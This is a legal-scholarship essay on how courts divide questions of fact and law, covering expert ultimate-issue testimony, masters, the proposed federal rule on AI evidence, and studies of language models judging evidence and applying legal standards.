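Proctor contrasts her approach with a functionalist one, under which some of the judgment involved in applying a rule counts as law. Functionalism grew out of legal realism, an early twentieth-century movement whose members thought that legal rules often fail to settle cases and that officials fill the gaps with policy judgments. John Dickinson, a law professor, wrote in 1927 that law and fact run into each other without a break, and that "the knife of policy alone effects an artificial cleavage" between them.

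A functionalist deciding who should judge the driver's carelessness would ask who has the right skills, whether the decider should be answerable to the public or independent of it, and how much drivers need a predictable rule. The *Lakeridge* test for mixed questions is similar, since it depends on which court is better placed to resolve them. According to Proctor, courts used to give a question to judges because it was legal, but now they call it legal because judges should decide it.

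Kenneth Culp Davis, who introduced the term "legislative facts", had a further reason for counting application as law. He argued in 1950 that every application of a legal concept makes its meaning more exact, a point Newman also makes. Davis thought courts were using a fiction when they called such a question factual so that an agency could decide it, and that they should admit they were leaving a question of law to experts.

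Whether applying a legal standard makes it more exact depends on who applies it. If an appellate court explains in a published opinion why driving at 38 mph was careless, it makes "reasonable care" more exact, and lower courts have to take the opinion into account. A jury's general verdict doesn't change what the standard means. Davis's argument therefore can't show that carelessness is a question of law before a court has decided who will answer it and whether the answer will bind anyone.

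Functionalism describes modern American practice better than formalism does, especially on appeal. Its weakness is that it allocates questions well only if courts are right about who is competent to decide them. Open Casebook's *The Province of Judge and Jury*, a teaching text, calls most of the courts' reasoning about competence "the stuff of fantasy", because research has undermined their beliefs about how well judges and juries can recognize false testimony. These beliefs also change with fashion. Proctor notes that faith in agency experts rose while faith in juries declined, and that both could change again.

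### What the definition changes in *Jarkesy*

The choice between the two approaches affects the jury's work in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices the financial markets, accused the investment fund manager George Jarkesy of fraud, decided the case itself, and ordered him to pay a penalty. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury in federal court, so the agency could no longer find the facts.

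Proctor points to the start of the opinion, where the Court listed the three antifraud provisions Jarkesy allegedly broke. The agency had written two of them. Proctor asks what the agency has already decided about the case if a trial judge reads those two regulations to the jury as law. If it interpreted the statutes, it did what *Loper Bright* reserves for courts. If it made new law, it did what, on a strict view of the Constitution, only Congress may do. If it judged what counts as fraud, it did what juries traditionally did as fact-finders, and Jarkesy has lost part of the jury trial he had just won.

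The driver could face the same problem. Suppose a statute forbids careless driving, and the licensing agency issues a regulation that anyone who exceeds the limit by more than 5 mph in the rain is careless. The jury finds that he was driving at 38 mph. A court that treats the regulation as law would tell the jurors that this finding decides the case. A formalist court would tell them only what the statute says, so they could still find that he was not careless.

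Under Proctor's approach, however, an agency's decision can sometimes bind the jury. She discusses *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about faxed advertisements. The statute applied to a "telephone facsimile machine", and the Federal Communications Commission had decided that this did not include online fax services. The trial judge thought he had to accept that decision, and the plaintiff, who had been suing on behalf of many recipients, received $6,000. The Supreme Court held that the judge could interpret the statute for himself. In Proctor's view, the answer might have been different if the statute had covered any machine that the agency designated, because the statute itself would then have made the agency's designation a decisive fact.

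That example weakens her point about Jarkesy. One of the statutes behind the regulations forbids deceptive devices used "in contravention of" the agency's rules, so Congress arguably made the existence of a rule part of the offense. The regulations might then bind a jury even under the formalist approach, unless the Constitution prevents Congress from giving an agency that much influence over a jury trial. Proctor leaves the question of that limit open, and the Court quoted the regulations without discussing the problem.

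### Value judgments

Simon (2023), in *Value Judgments in Judicial Reasoning, and the Instability of the Fact-Law Distinction*, links the distinction's instability to the values that judges bring to their reasoning. An argument that value judgments make the distinction unstable needs two premises: that people make value judgments when they answer questions courts call factual, and that value judgments don't belong on the factual side. If both are true, courts can't keep questions of fact and questions of law apart.

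The first premise is true, but it covers less than it seems to. A juror who decides that the bystander is an unreliable witness is evaluating something. An essay on Anchoring Truths, *Judicial Value Judgments and the Common Good*, accepts that identifying a truthful witness takes evaluative judgment "of a sort", but argues that it does not require a moral norm. That seems right. The bystander's speed estimates are good or bad depending on how close they are to cars' real speeds, and jurors who disagree about road safety could agree on that. Carelessness is different because it depends on how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable.

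Formalists would reject the second premise. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the president call out the militia when there was "imminent danger of invasion". The Court treated whether the danger existed as a question of fact, and held that the president's decision on it was conclusive. The president had to judge how much danger was enough, as jurors do when they decide whether a driver took too great a risk. Showing that such decisions involve values is a good objection to the view that courts give value-free questions to juries and keep the rest for judges, but not to the line between fact and law itself, which never separated values from facts.

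Value judgments cause formalists more trouble with questions of law than with questions of fact. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges cannot work out what the law means without moral reasoning, while H. L. A. Hart thought they could. Suppose the judge in the driver's case has to explain whether reasonable care requires drivers to give a pedestrian's safety more weight than their own convenience. If Dworkin is right, the answer will depend partly on the judge's own moral views, and it will be hard to say that the rule came entirely from someone else. Proctor takes no position on how judges should find the law, but she needs one, because her line depends on judges being able to tell when they have stopped finding the rule and started choosing it.

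### Who should judge the driver

Allen and Pardo, the functionalists and Proctor all accept that "fact" and "law" are conventional labels that courts use to assign decisions. They also agree that someone must judge whether 38 mph and 150 feet amount to carelessness, and that the judge's instructions will often not settle the question. They disagree about who should make that judgment.

If the licensing agency had penalized the driver, Davis would have said that whether the driver was careless was a question of law, though a court might still leave it to the agency's experts. Proctor says the legal scholar Jeffrey Pojanowski would call it a question of policy. A formalist would call it a question of fact, to be decided by the agency if Congress had said so and the Constitution allowed it, and otherwise by a jury.

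Nunn also rejects the formal view that questions of law and fact differ in kind, although he thinks any first-year law student could classify the easy ones. He approaches the rest through procedural justice, which concerns whether a decision is reached fairly, apart from its result. That is a sensible question to ask about a driver's trial, but the answer may not favor either a judge or a jury. The driver might think it fairest to have a judge who must give reasons he can appeal, while the pedestrian might prefer twelve jurors who walk on the same streets.

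Solomon doubts that the jury has to decide carelessness. He revisits the disagreement between Holmes and Cardozo over the railroad crossings and argues that judges could set more of the rules about what counts as careful. *Goodman* shows how that can go wrong, but one bad rule doesn't show that every such rule would be bad. A rule about driving without headlights would leave out far fewer relevant details than the *Goodman* rule did.

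A formalist can leave evaluative judgments to jurors without treating them as lawmakers, because a jury's judgment applies to one case and the next jury may disagree. That reason would apply much less to an AI fact-finder that decided thousands of cases. If the system always judged 38 mph in heavy rain to be careless, drivers would have to treat its judgment as a rule, although no lawmaker had made it.

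## Experts and court-appointed masters who may report but not decide

Courts often take facts from people who know more than the judge or jury but have no authority to decide the case. An expert witness, such as an engineer who works out a driver's speed from skid marks, is allowed to give opinions because of training or experience. A judge can also appoint a master, often a practicing lawyer or a retired judge, to hear evidence and write findings for the court. Courts have mostly tried to stop experts from deciding cases by restricting what they may say, and masters by insisting that the judge make the decision.

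### The old ban on ultimate issues

By the late nineteenth century, several American states had an ultimate-issue rule, which barred witnesses from answering the question that would decide the claim or charge. The U.S. Supreme Court collected examples in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). An Illinois court worried in 1873 that if a witness answered that question, the jurors would have "no other duty" than to record his finding. In an 1899 Iowa case, a witness could describe a dead woman's state of mind when she made her will, but could not say whether she had the mental capacity to make one. In a 1933 Michigan malpractice case, a witness could not say that malpractice alone had caused the patient's condition, but could say that it might have.

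The Michigan distinction made the evidence worse. A witness who was certain about the cause had to sound doubtful, and jurors who heard only that malpractice "could" have caused the injury might reasonably have thought the witness had other causes in mind. The engineer in the driver's case would have had the same difficulty if he was sure the driver's speed caused the collision.

The reason for the ban was also weak. An Oregon court pointed out in 1931 that jurors can always disbelieve a witness or doubt his judgment. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American evidence scholar of the period, complained that the rule kept out testimony where jurors most needed help. A treatise chapter, *§ 24.06 Ultimate Issue Rule*, gives the example of a chemist who testifies that a substance the police seized is cocaine. The substance's identity is an element of the crime, and few jurors could determine it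 by looking at the powder.

Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence abolished the ban on opinions about ultimate issues in federal courts in 1975. In their note to the rule, its drafters called the ban "unduly restrictive" and hard to apply. Under what is now Rule 704(a), an opinion is "not objectionable just because it embraces an ultimate issue".

### Words that experts must still avoid

Courts still exclude opinions that merely tell jurors which legal conclusion to reach. The case notes in Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rule 704. Opinion on ultimate issue* include a 1985 decision that a witness should not have said whether the defendants were negligent. The engineer could testify that the car was going 38 mph and needed 190 feet to stop, and that the driver could see only 150 feet. Many courts would probably also let him say that 38 mph was too fast for the driver to stop in time. He could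 not add that the driver was negligent, even though the jurors would already know from his testimony that he thought so.

The restriction is still useful, because "negligent" has a legal meaning that an engineer may not know. He might think that any avoidable mistake is negligent, or that only wild driving is. The advisory committee's note to Rule 704 gives an example in which a lawyer may not ask whether a man had the capacity to make a will. The lawyer may ask whether the man could understand what property he had and who would naturally expect to inherit it, and could form a rational plan for dividing it. A "yes" to either question settles the issue, but the second question lets jurors see what the witness is claiming and compare it with the judge's instructions. The restriction therefore makes an expert's report clearer but does little to reduce its influence on the verdict.

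### Hinckley and Rule 704(b)

Congress brought back part of the old ban after the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981. Experts for the two sides disagreed about whether Hinckley was insane, and the jury surprised many people by finding him not guilty by reason of insanity. In 1984 Congress added Rule 704(b), which applies only in criminal cases and bars experts from giving an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state or condition that is an element of the crime or of a defense. The rule reserves those matters for "the trier of fact alone", meaning the fact-finder.

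A psychiatrist can still diagnose the defendant and describe the symptoms, which may leave the jury very little to decide. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts a discussion of a hypothetical mother who kills her child. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck thought an expert should report whether she had truly mistaken her victim's identity. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether finding that she thought she was killing the devil would necessarily mean she did not intend to kill her child. The mother's belief is a historical fact, which Halleck could report without using any legal term, and any juror could then infer that she lacked intent.

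The psychologists Solomon Fulero and Norman Finkel tested whether the ban on experts saying if a defendant was insane affects verdicts in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony* (1991). They gave mock jurors insanity cases in which the experts stopped at a diagnosis, went on to describe the defendant's thinking in nearly legal terms, or said whether he was insane. The verdicts did not differ significantly, though a single study with mock jurors could easily miss a modest effect. The study also doesn't show whether the jurors supplied the missing conclusion themselves, which would make the ban useless, or paid little attention to the experts, which would make it unnecessary.

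### Most couriers know

In August 2020 Delilah Diaz drove from Mexico to a US border crossing with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in the car. Its retail value was about $368,550. She said the car was her boyfriend's and that she knew nothing about any drugs. Prosecutors had to prove that she knew, so they called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, as an expert on how traffickers work. Flood had not been involved in her case.

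The trial judge would not let Flood testify that all couriers know what they are carrying, but allowed him to say that most do. Flood explained that a trafficker who uses an unknowing driver cannot be sure where the drugs will end up and has to recover them without being noticed. He conceded on cross-examination that traffickers sometimes take that risk. The jury convicted Diaz. Before her sentencing, she admitted that she had invented the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs before.

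The Supreme Court upheld her conviction by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, agreed that an expert could not say that everyone in Diaz's position knows about the drugs, because "everyone" includes Diaz. But testimony that most couriers know left the jurors to decide whether she was like most couriers. Thomas also reasoned that because Rule 704(b) is an exception to a rule that allows opinions on ultimate issues, it should forbid only some of those opinions. If it covered everything that merely concerned a defendant's state of mind, it would be broader than the ban on ultimate-issue opinions that Congress had abolished.

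Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, pointed out that Flood plainly could not have testified that Diaz "most likely knew", and he saw no real difference between that and saying that most people like her know. If an expert testified that 99 percent of couriers know, he argued, the Court would have to either invent a limit or allow the testimony and leave the rule with almost no effect. He also questioned the quality of the evidence. Agents had once testified that all couriers know, until the government encountered too many who didn't. And each conviction that an agent's testimony helps to win may become part of the experience the next agent relies on.

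Suppose the driver had left the scene after hitting the pedestrian and was charged with knowingly leaving an accident. In a court that followed Rule 704(b), an expert could not testify that the driver knew he had hit someone. After *Diaz*, the expert could testify that most drivers who hit a pedestrian at 38 mph notice. If the figure was 99 percent and the jurors knew nothing else about the driver, they should be 99 percent sure that he noticed too. But jurors usually know much more. Diaz's jury heard that she had seen her supposed boyfriend two or three times at most and did not know his phone number, and those details could have persuaded the jury without Flood's testimony.

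Thomas had the better reading of the rule. Diaz's own expert, a car mechanic, had told the jury that a driver would have had no way to suspect that the drugs were there, and Diaz admitted that Gorsuch's interpretation would have excluded that evidence. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, added that defendants may need experts to explain how a mental illness or years of domestic abuse usually affects people. But Gorsuch was right that an expert who prepares carefully can now come within a word or two of the forbidden opinion. Brown and Murphy, two professors who had submitted a brief in the case, criticized both sides in *In Opinion on 704(b), the Majority and Dissent Reveal Ignorance* (2024) for misunderstanding how people commonly infer mental states.

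Rules about an expert's wording are hard to enforce because an expert can suggest the forbidden conclusion in many different words. An AI fact-finder told never to write "negligent" or "knew" could comply and still report that most drivers in the same position had noticed the impact.

### Masters and the judge's duty to decide

A master does more of the court's work than an expert and can run hearings, take testimony and write findings on disputed issues. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 limits when a trial judge can appoint one. The judge can do so if the parties agree. Without their agreement, the judge can use a master for matters before or after trial that no available judge could handle effectively and in time. The judge can also have a master hold trial proceedings on issues that no jury will decide, but only if an exceptional condition, an accounting or a difficult calculation of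 damages calls for it.

Before appointing a master, the judge must let the parties comment and must consider whether the expense is fair to them. The appointment order must state the master's duties and when the master may talk privately with the judge or one side. After the master reports, the parties normally have 21 days to object. The judge may adopt the findings, change them, reject them, or send the report back with instructions.

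If a party objects to a master's finding of fact, the judge must normally decide that point de novo. The parties can agree, with the judge's approval, to clear-error review or, in some cases, to treat the master's findings as final. The judge must always decide objections to the master's conclusions of law de novo, whatever the parties agree.

Suppose a master heard the driver's case in place of a judge and found that the driver was going 38 mph. If the driver objected, and the trial judge believed the data recorder, she would have to find 32 mph. If she had heard the witnesses herself and found 38 mph, an appellate judge who believed the recorder would have to let her finding stand. The master saw the witnesses too, so the usual argument for deferring to whoever heard them supports his finding as much as hers. The rules differ because the parties are entitled to a decision by a judge, whom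 the Constitution protects from dismissal and pay cuts. A master may be a private lawyer with other clients, and the parties often pay him.

Masters had more power before Rule 53 was amended in 2003. Until then, trial judges in cases without juries had to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly erroneous. A judge who referred a whole trial to a master was therefore giving up most of the decision, a practice the Supreme Court stopped in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957).

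Walter La Buy, a federal trial judge in Chicago, had two antitrust cases about shoe repair supplies. The plaintiffs, including the owners of many small repair shops, complained of price-fixing and of unfair discounts to favored buyers. La Buy sent both cases to a master for trial because they were complicated, would take a long time, and had come up when his calendar was full. The parties objected, and an appeals court ordered him to take the cases back.

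The Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four. Justice Clark, writing for the majority, called the references "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". He did not accept a crowded calendar as an exceptional condition, since most courts had one. He thought the difficulty of an antitrust trial was a reason to have an experienced judge conduct it. La Buy could still have used a master for narrower work, such as calculating damages after he decided who was liable. The dissenters mainly worried that appeals courts would interfere too often in cases still in progress.

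The delegation in *La Buy* was easy to police in one respect, because the judge had set out what he was handing over in a signed order. A judge can delegate just as much by adopting a report without checking it, and *United States v. Raddatz* (1980) shows how little the law can do about this. A magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles some matters for trial judges, had heard conflicting testimony about what federal agents had promised a suspect, and he believed the agents. The trial judge had to decide the question de novo, or afresh, but he accepted the magistrate judge's view without hearing any of the witnesses himself. The Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, holding that the statute required a fresh decision but not a fresh hearing.

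A court's duty to decide can still affect a case, as it did when Florida sued Georgia for using too much river water. States bring such suits directly in the Supreme Court, which appoints a master to take the evidence. The first master recommended in 2017 that Florida should lose. The Court disagreed with his approach the following year and sent the case back for more findings. A second master made the same recommendation, and in 2021 the justices accepted it, but only after reviewing the record for themselves and finding that Florida had not proved that Georgia's water use had ruined Florida's oyster fishery.

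Courts have had more success making judges decide than controlling how experts phrase their opinions. A party can object to a particular finding by the master, and the judge has to answer the objection, without anyone having to settle whether "most" is close enough to "all". If a judge openly hands the whole case to a master, a higher court can make her take it back. But it is hard to distinguish a judge who agrees with the master from one who has barely read his report. The method is also of little use with jurors, because a judge can tell them to make up their own minds about what an expert said, but a general verdict does not show whether they did.

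### Machine output without an expert

A lawyer can ask the engineer how he measured the skid marks and why he trusted the data recorder. If the engineer uses software to reach his opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side that called him to show that his methods are reliable. But a party might instead offer the software's answer on its own, or through a witness who does not know how the software works. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, describes someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He reports that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness.

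In an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. In the driver's case, an officer might upload photographs of the skid marks to a chatbot and tell the jury that it estimated the driver's speed at 38 mph.

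In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same opinion from a human witness. That party would have had to show four things that Rule 702 already requires of experts: that the output would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts or data, and came from reliable methods, and that those methods had been applied reliably to the case. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

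More than 70 written comments arrived before the February 2026 deadline, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that a computer printout would literally qualify. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts now admit routinely. Others worried about what technical experts would cost people with little money.

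Commenters also disagreed about whether courts needed the rule. Some wanted to wait until AI evidence caused more problems, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already being used in criminal trials without experts. Others feared that the rule would encourage this by showing parties how to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this". Her answer is persuasive because a rule that adds conditions to something courts already permit is unlikely to make it easier, though it might make it seem more legitimate.

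The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side and, normally, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as good validation tests. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the court should usually exclude it, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it rarely makes mistakes. The explanatory note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

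The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition is also a problem, because it could include much ordinary software, such as a program that predicts a delivery time from traffic data.

Both versions address reliability but leave open which conclusions a machine may report. Rule 704(b) may not fill that gap, because it applies only to expert witnesses. If a border officer testifying as a lay witness had reported a chatbot's conclusion that Diaz knew about the drugs, Rule 704(b) would not clearly have excluded it, though it would have excluded the same opinion from Flood. Under the redraft, a judge would probably exclude the chatbot's conclusion as unreliable. But a system with an excellent record of identifying guilty couriers might pass the reliability test, and the jury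 would then hear a conclusion that human experts are not allowed to give.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing the redraft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. At panels in Boston on October 15, speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a version takes effect, a judge who wants to keep out the officer's chatbot estimate of 38 mph will have to rely on the general rules about relevance, authenticity and unfair prejudice, or decide that the estimate is expert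 testimony and apply Rule 702.

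## Experiments on AI systems finding facts and applying legal standards

A judge deciding whether a chatbot's estimate of 38 mph is reliable would want to know how often such systems are right. Researchers have tested many large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, in legal roles. Most of these experiments give the model a settled account of what happened, so they test its ability to apply law more than its ability to find facts.

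### Finding facts

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) comes closest to a pure test of fact-finding. The researchers built a system called the Tribunal and had it check 300 claims against fixed evidence. One part of the system proposes a finding and supplies quotations to support it. An auditor then reads the quotations without seeing the proposed finding. The system accepts the finding only if the auditor reads the quotations the same way and none of the system's rules blocks the inference.

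In each of six versions, the Tribunal certified an answer for about half of the claims and abstained on nearly all the others. Despite these abstentions, 19 to 23 percent of the certified answers were wrong. Using larger models made little difference. The system was right on 156 claims with 27-billion-parameter models in every role and on 164 with 9-billion-parameter models, a difference that could be due to chance. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) Both sizes are small compared with the leading commercial models, which might do better.

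A court could not easily use a fact-finder that abstains this often. If the evidence about the driver's speed were evenly balanced, the judge could decide the issue by applying the burden of proof. But an abstention might only mean that two parts of the system interpreted a quotation differently, and the pedestrian should not lose her case for that reason.

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested how models weigh evidence. They asked hundreds of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how incriminating four pieces of criminal evidence were. They then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 those people's demographic details and asked what ratings such jurors would give. The human ratings differed from the group's average by 2.03 points. The typical error was 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude. Claude's ratings were on average 2.34 points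 too low, while Gemini's were 0.81 too high.

These errors measure how far the models' ratings were from the mock jurors' ratings, and the jurors may have misjudged the evidence themselves. The models also had to imitate particular people rather than give their own best reading. The consistent lean is still a concern, because a system that always rates evidence two points weaker than people do would help defendants in every case without making any single statement that a judge could identify as false. Harrington and Stillwell reduced the errors by training an open-source model on their human ratings, but that only works if reliable human ratings already exist.

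ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025, according to UNC School of Law. Law students argued a fictional robbery case modeled on a real one, and the systems read the testimony as text. The main dispute was whether a 17-year-old who was present at the robbery shared his co-defendant's criminal intent, which is a question of historical fact. All three systems acquitted him, although the judge in the real case had convicted and an appeals court had upheld the conviction. The trial is only anecdotal evidence, and the disagreement doesn't show who was right, since nobody can check what the boy intended.

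Text also leaves out how witnesses looked and sounded. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats this as a serious obstacle, but people detect lies only slightly better than chance even when they can see the speaker.

Real trial records are also much longer than the materials in these tests. In Judicature, a federal judge described trying out AI on a Texas election law case with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The judge considered whether AI can locate documents and summarize testimony. Both tasks would help a judge find facts, but neither requires the system to decide which of two witnesses to believe.

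### Applying a rule to settled facts

Models have done much better when the facts were settled and the law gave a fairly clear answer. The best-known experiment reused a design that researchers had already tried on judges. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. Versions of the case differed in whether a weak precedent supported the ruling under appeal and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The defendant's personal characteristics were legally irrelevant.

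The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the precedent, though law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students at elite American law schools and found the opposite pattern in the students, whose decisions were associated with the precedent but not with sympathy.

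In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. Its decisions, like the students', followed the precedent and were unaffected by sympathy. They reworded the prompt in several ways to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

They did not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also argued that GPT-4o had decided like a student, and that few people think students judge better than professionals.

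That argument is weaker than it looks. Judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule, but a defendant's seeming likable is not obviously a good reason to go easier on him in a war crimes case. Ignoring a weak precedent is easier to defend. The experiment also had only 31 judges across four versions of the case, or about eight per version, so it gives at best a rough idea of how judges behave.

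Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case closer to the driver's. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. Each judge had to choose which state's law applied. Some were asked to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others were asked to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard that favors the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which side deserved more sympathy.

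Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a blog, they add that the judges leaned somewhat toward plaintiffs. Judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard also tended to fall back on the older place-of-accident rule.

GPT-5 reportedly reached the legally correct answer in 100 percent of its runs, while the judges did so in 52 percent of their decisions. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. Posner and Saran counted a decision as correct if it matched what the legal doctrine appears to require on a plain reading, and as an error if it didn't. They acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may depart from that reading by using discretion the standard allows. This is a better defense of the judges assigned to South Dakota than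 of those assigned to Wyoming, whose rule left little discretion.

The judges behind the 52 percent figure may have been consistently following their own idea of fairness, rather than trying to follow the law and failing. They were choosing between two states' laws, so a judge who ignored the choice-of-law rule could easily be right about half the time. In a 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If the cap applied in half of the versions of the case, a judge who always awarded full compensation would score 50 percent.

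GPT-5 had an easier task than most judges do. The outcome of the case depended on one technical question, and the facts were undisputed. The original paper was also public before OpenAI released the model, so the training data may have included a discussion of the answer. The result is still good evidence that a model can apply a known rule to given facts more consistently than judges working under time pressure.

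*Silicon Formalism* ends by asking whether error-free formalism makes models better or worse than human judges, but does not answer. Posner was more skeptical in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. He said that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and may leave out the real ones. He also doubted that a model's stated reasons are what produced its answer. If a case could go either way, he said, he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

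Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested formalism more directly. They ran six experiments using short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with the fair result, and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against fairness, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide justly, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do.

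A model given the first instruction would probably convict the man who pulled down the dangerous garden wall after his son's death, and a model given the second would probably acquit him. Whoever writes the instruction would then decide the case, perhaps without knowing any of its facts.

Models that apply rules formalistically can still be swayed by irrelevant facts about people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for two human biases. The models showed less of the halo effect than humans do, but more of the virtuous-victim effect. In the halo effect, one good quality improves people's opinion of everything else about a person. In the virtuous-victim effect, people think better of someone's character because that person has suffered a wrong. In the driver's case, a model might correctly ignore his respectable job but still give the pedestrian's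 testimony too much credit because she was hurt.

### Applying an open standard

Whether someone was careless has no plainly correct answer in cases like the driver's, so researchers have mostly compared models' judgments with those of ordinary people. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies of how lay people judge negligence, consent and contracts. He assigned the versions of the case at random and started a fresh session for each decision, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

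The models reproduced some human patterns that differ from what law textbooks teach. When judging negligence, they gave more weight to whether someone had behaved as others do than to whether the harm a precaution would prevent justified its burden. In the driver's case, the speed of other cars on the street would matter more than the minutes he would have lost by slowing down. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, overstating some effects and understating others.

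Arbel suggests using models as a kind of dictionary for reasonableness that judges could consult and openly depart from. This limit is sensible because the factual question of what most people would call careless is separate from the normative question of whether the law should agree with them. But the two are easy to confuse. A report that "most people would call this driving careless" resembles the testimony in *Diaz* that most couriers know about the drugs, and jurors might treat it as settling whether the driver was careless under the law.

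In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. About half of the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what amount would be ideal. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times and told it to answer without explaining its reasoning.

The models' answers usually fell within the human range. The two sets of answers differed by a statistically significant amount on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four. Patel and colleagues thought the models tended to favor the government and perhaps companies:

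| Question | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
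| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Some of this may reflect legal knowledge rather than a political lean. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and the question asked what was "legally reasonable". Most models also said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, a common period in state laws. A model that repeats a statutory number is applying a memorized rule. That may be right when the law fixes a number, but it is a poor way to apply a standard meant to vary with the circumstances.

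The models also agreed with one another much more than people did. On 20 of the 25 questions, the spread of answers differed significantly between models and people, usually because the models' answers were clustered. Polling 26 models about the driver would therefore be like asking a few people several times. Kohli found the same problem with a panel of AI judges. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and better-educated people, but Patel and colleagues call for larger samples before anyone relies on that finding.

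Models can produce the same number and still differ sharply on what to do with it. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five models about breaking a contract. In the scenario, a business receives a better offer from someone else and could break its contract, compensate the other side in full and still come out ahead. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with that, since they think a contract gives a choice between performing and paying. Others think the business should keep its promise.

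In the basic version of the case, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 percent of the time. Yet every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points, and left GPT-5's at 100 percent.

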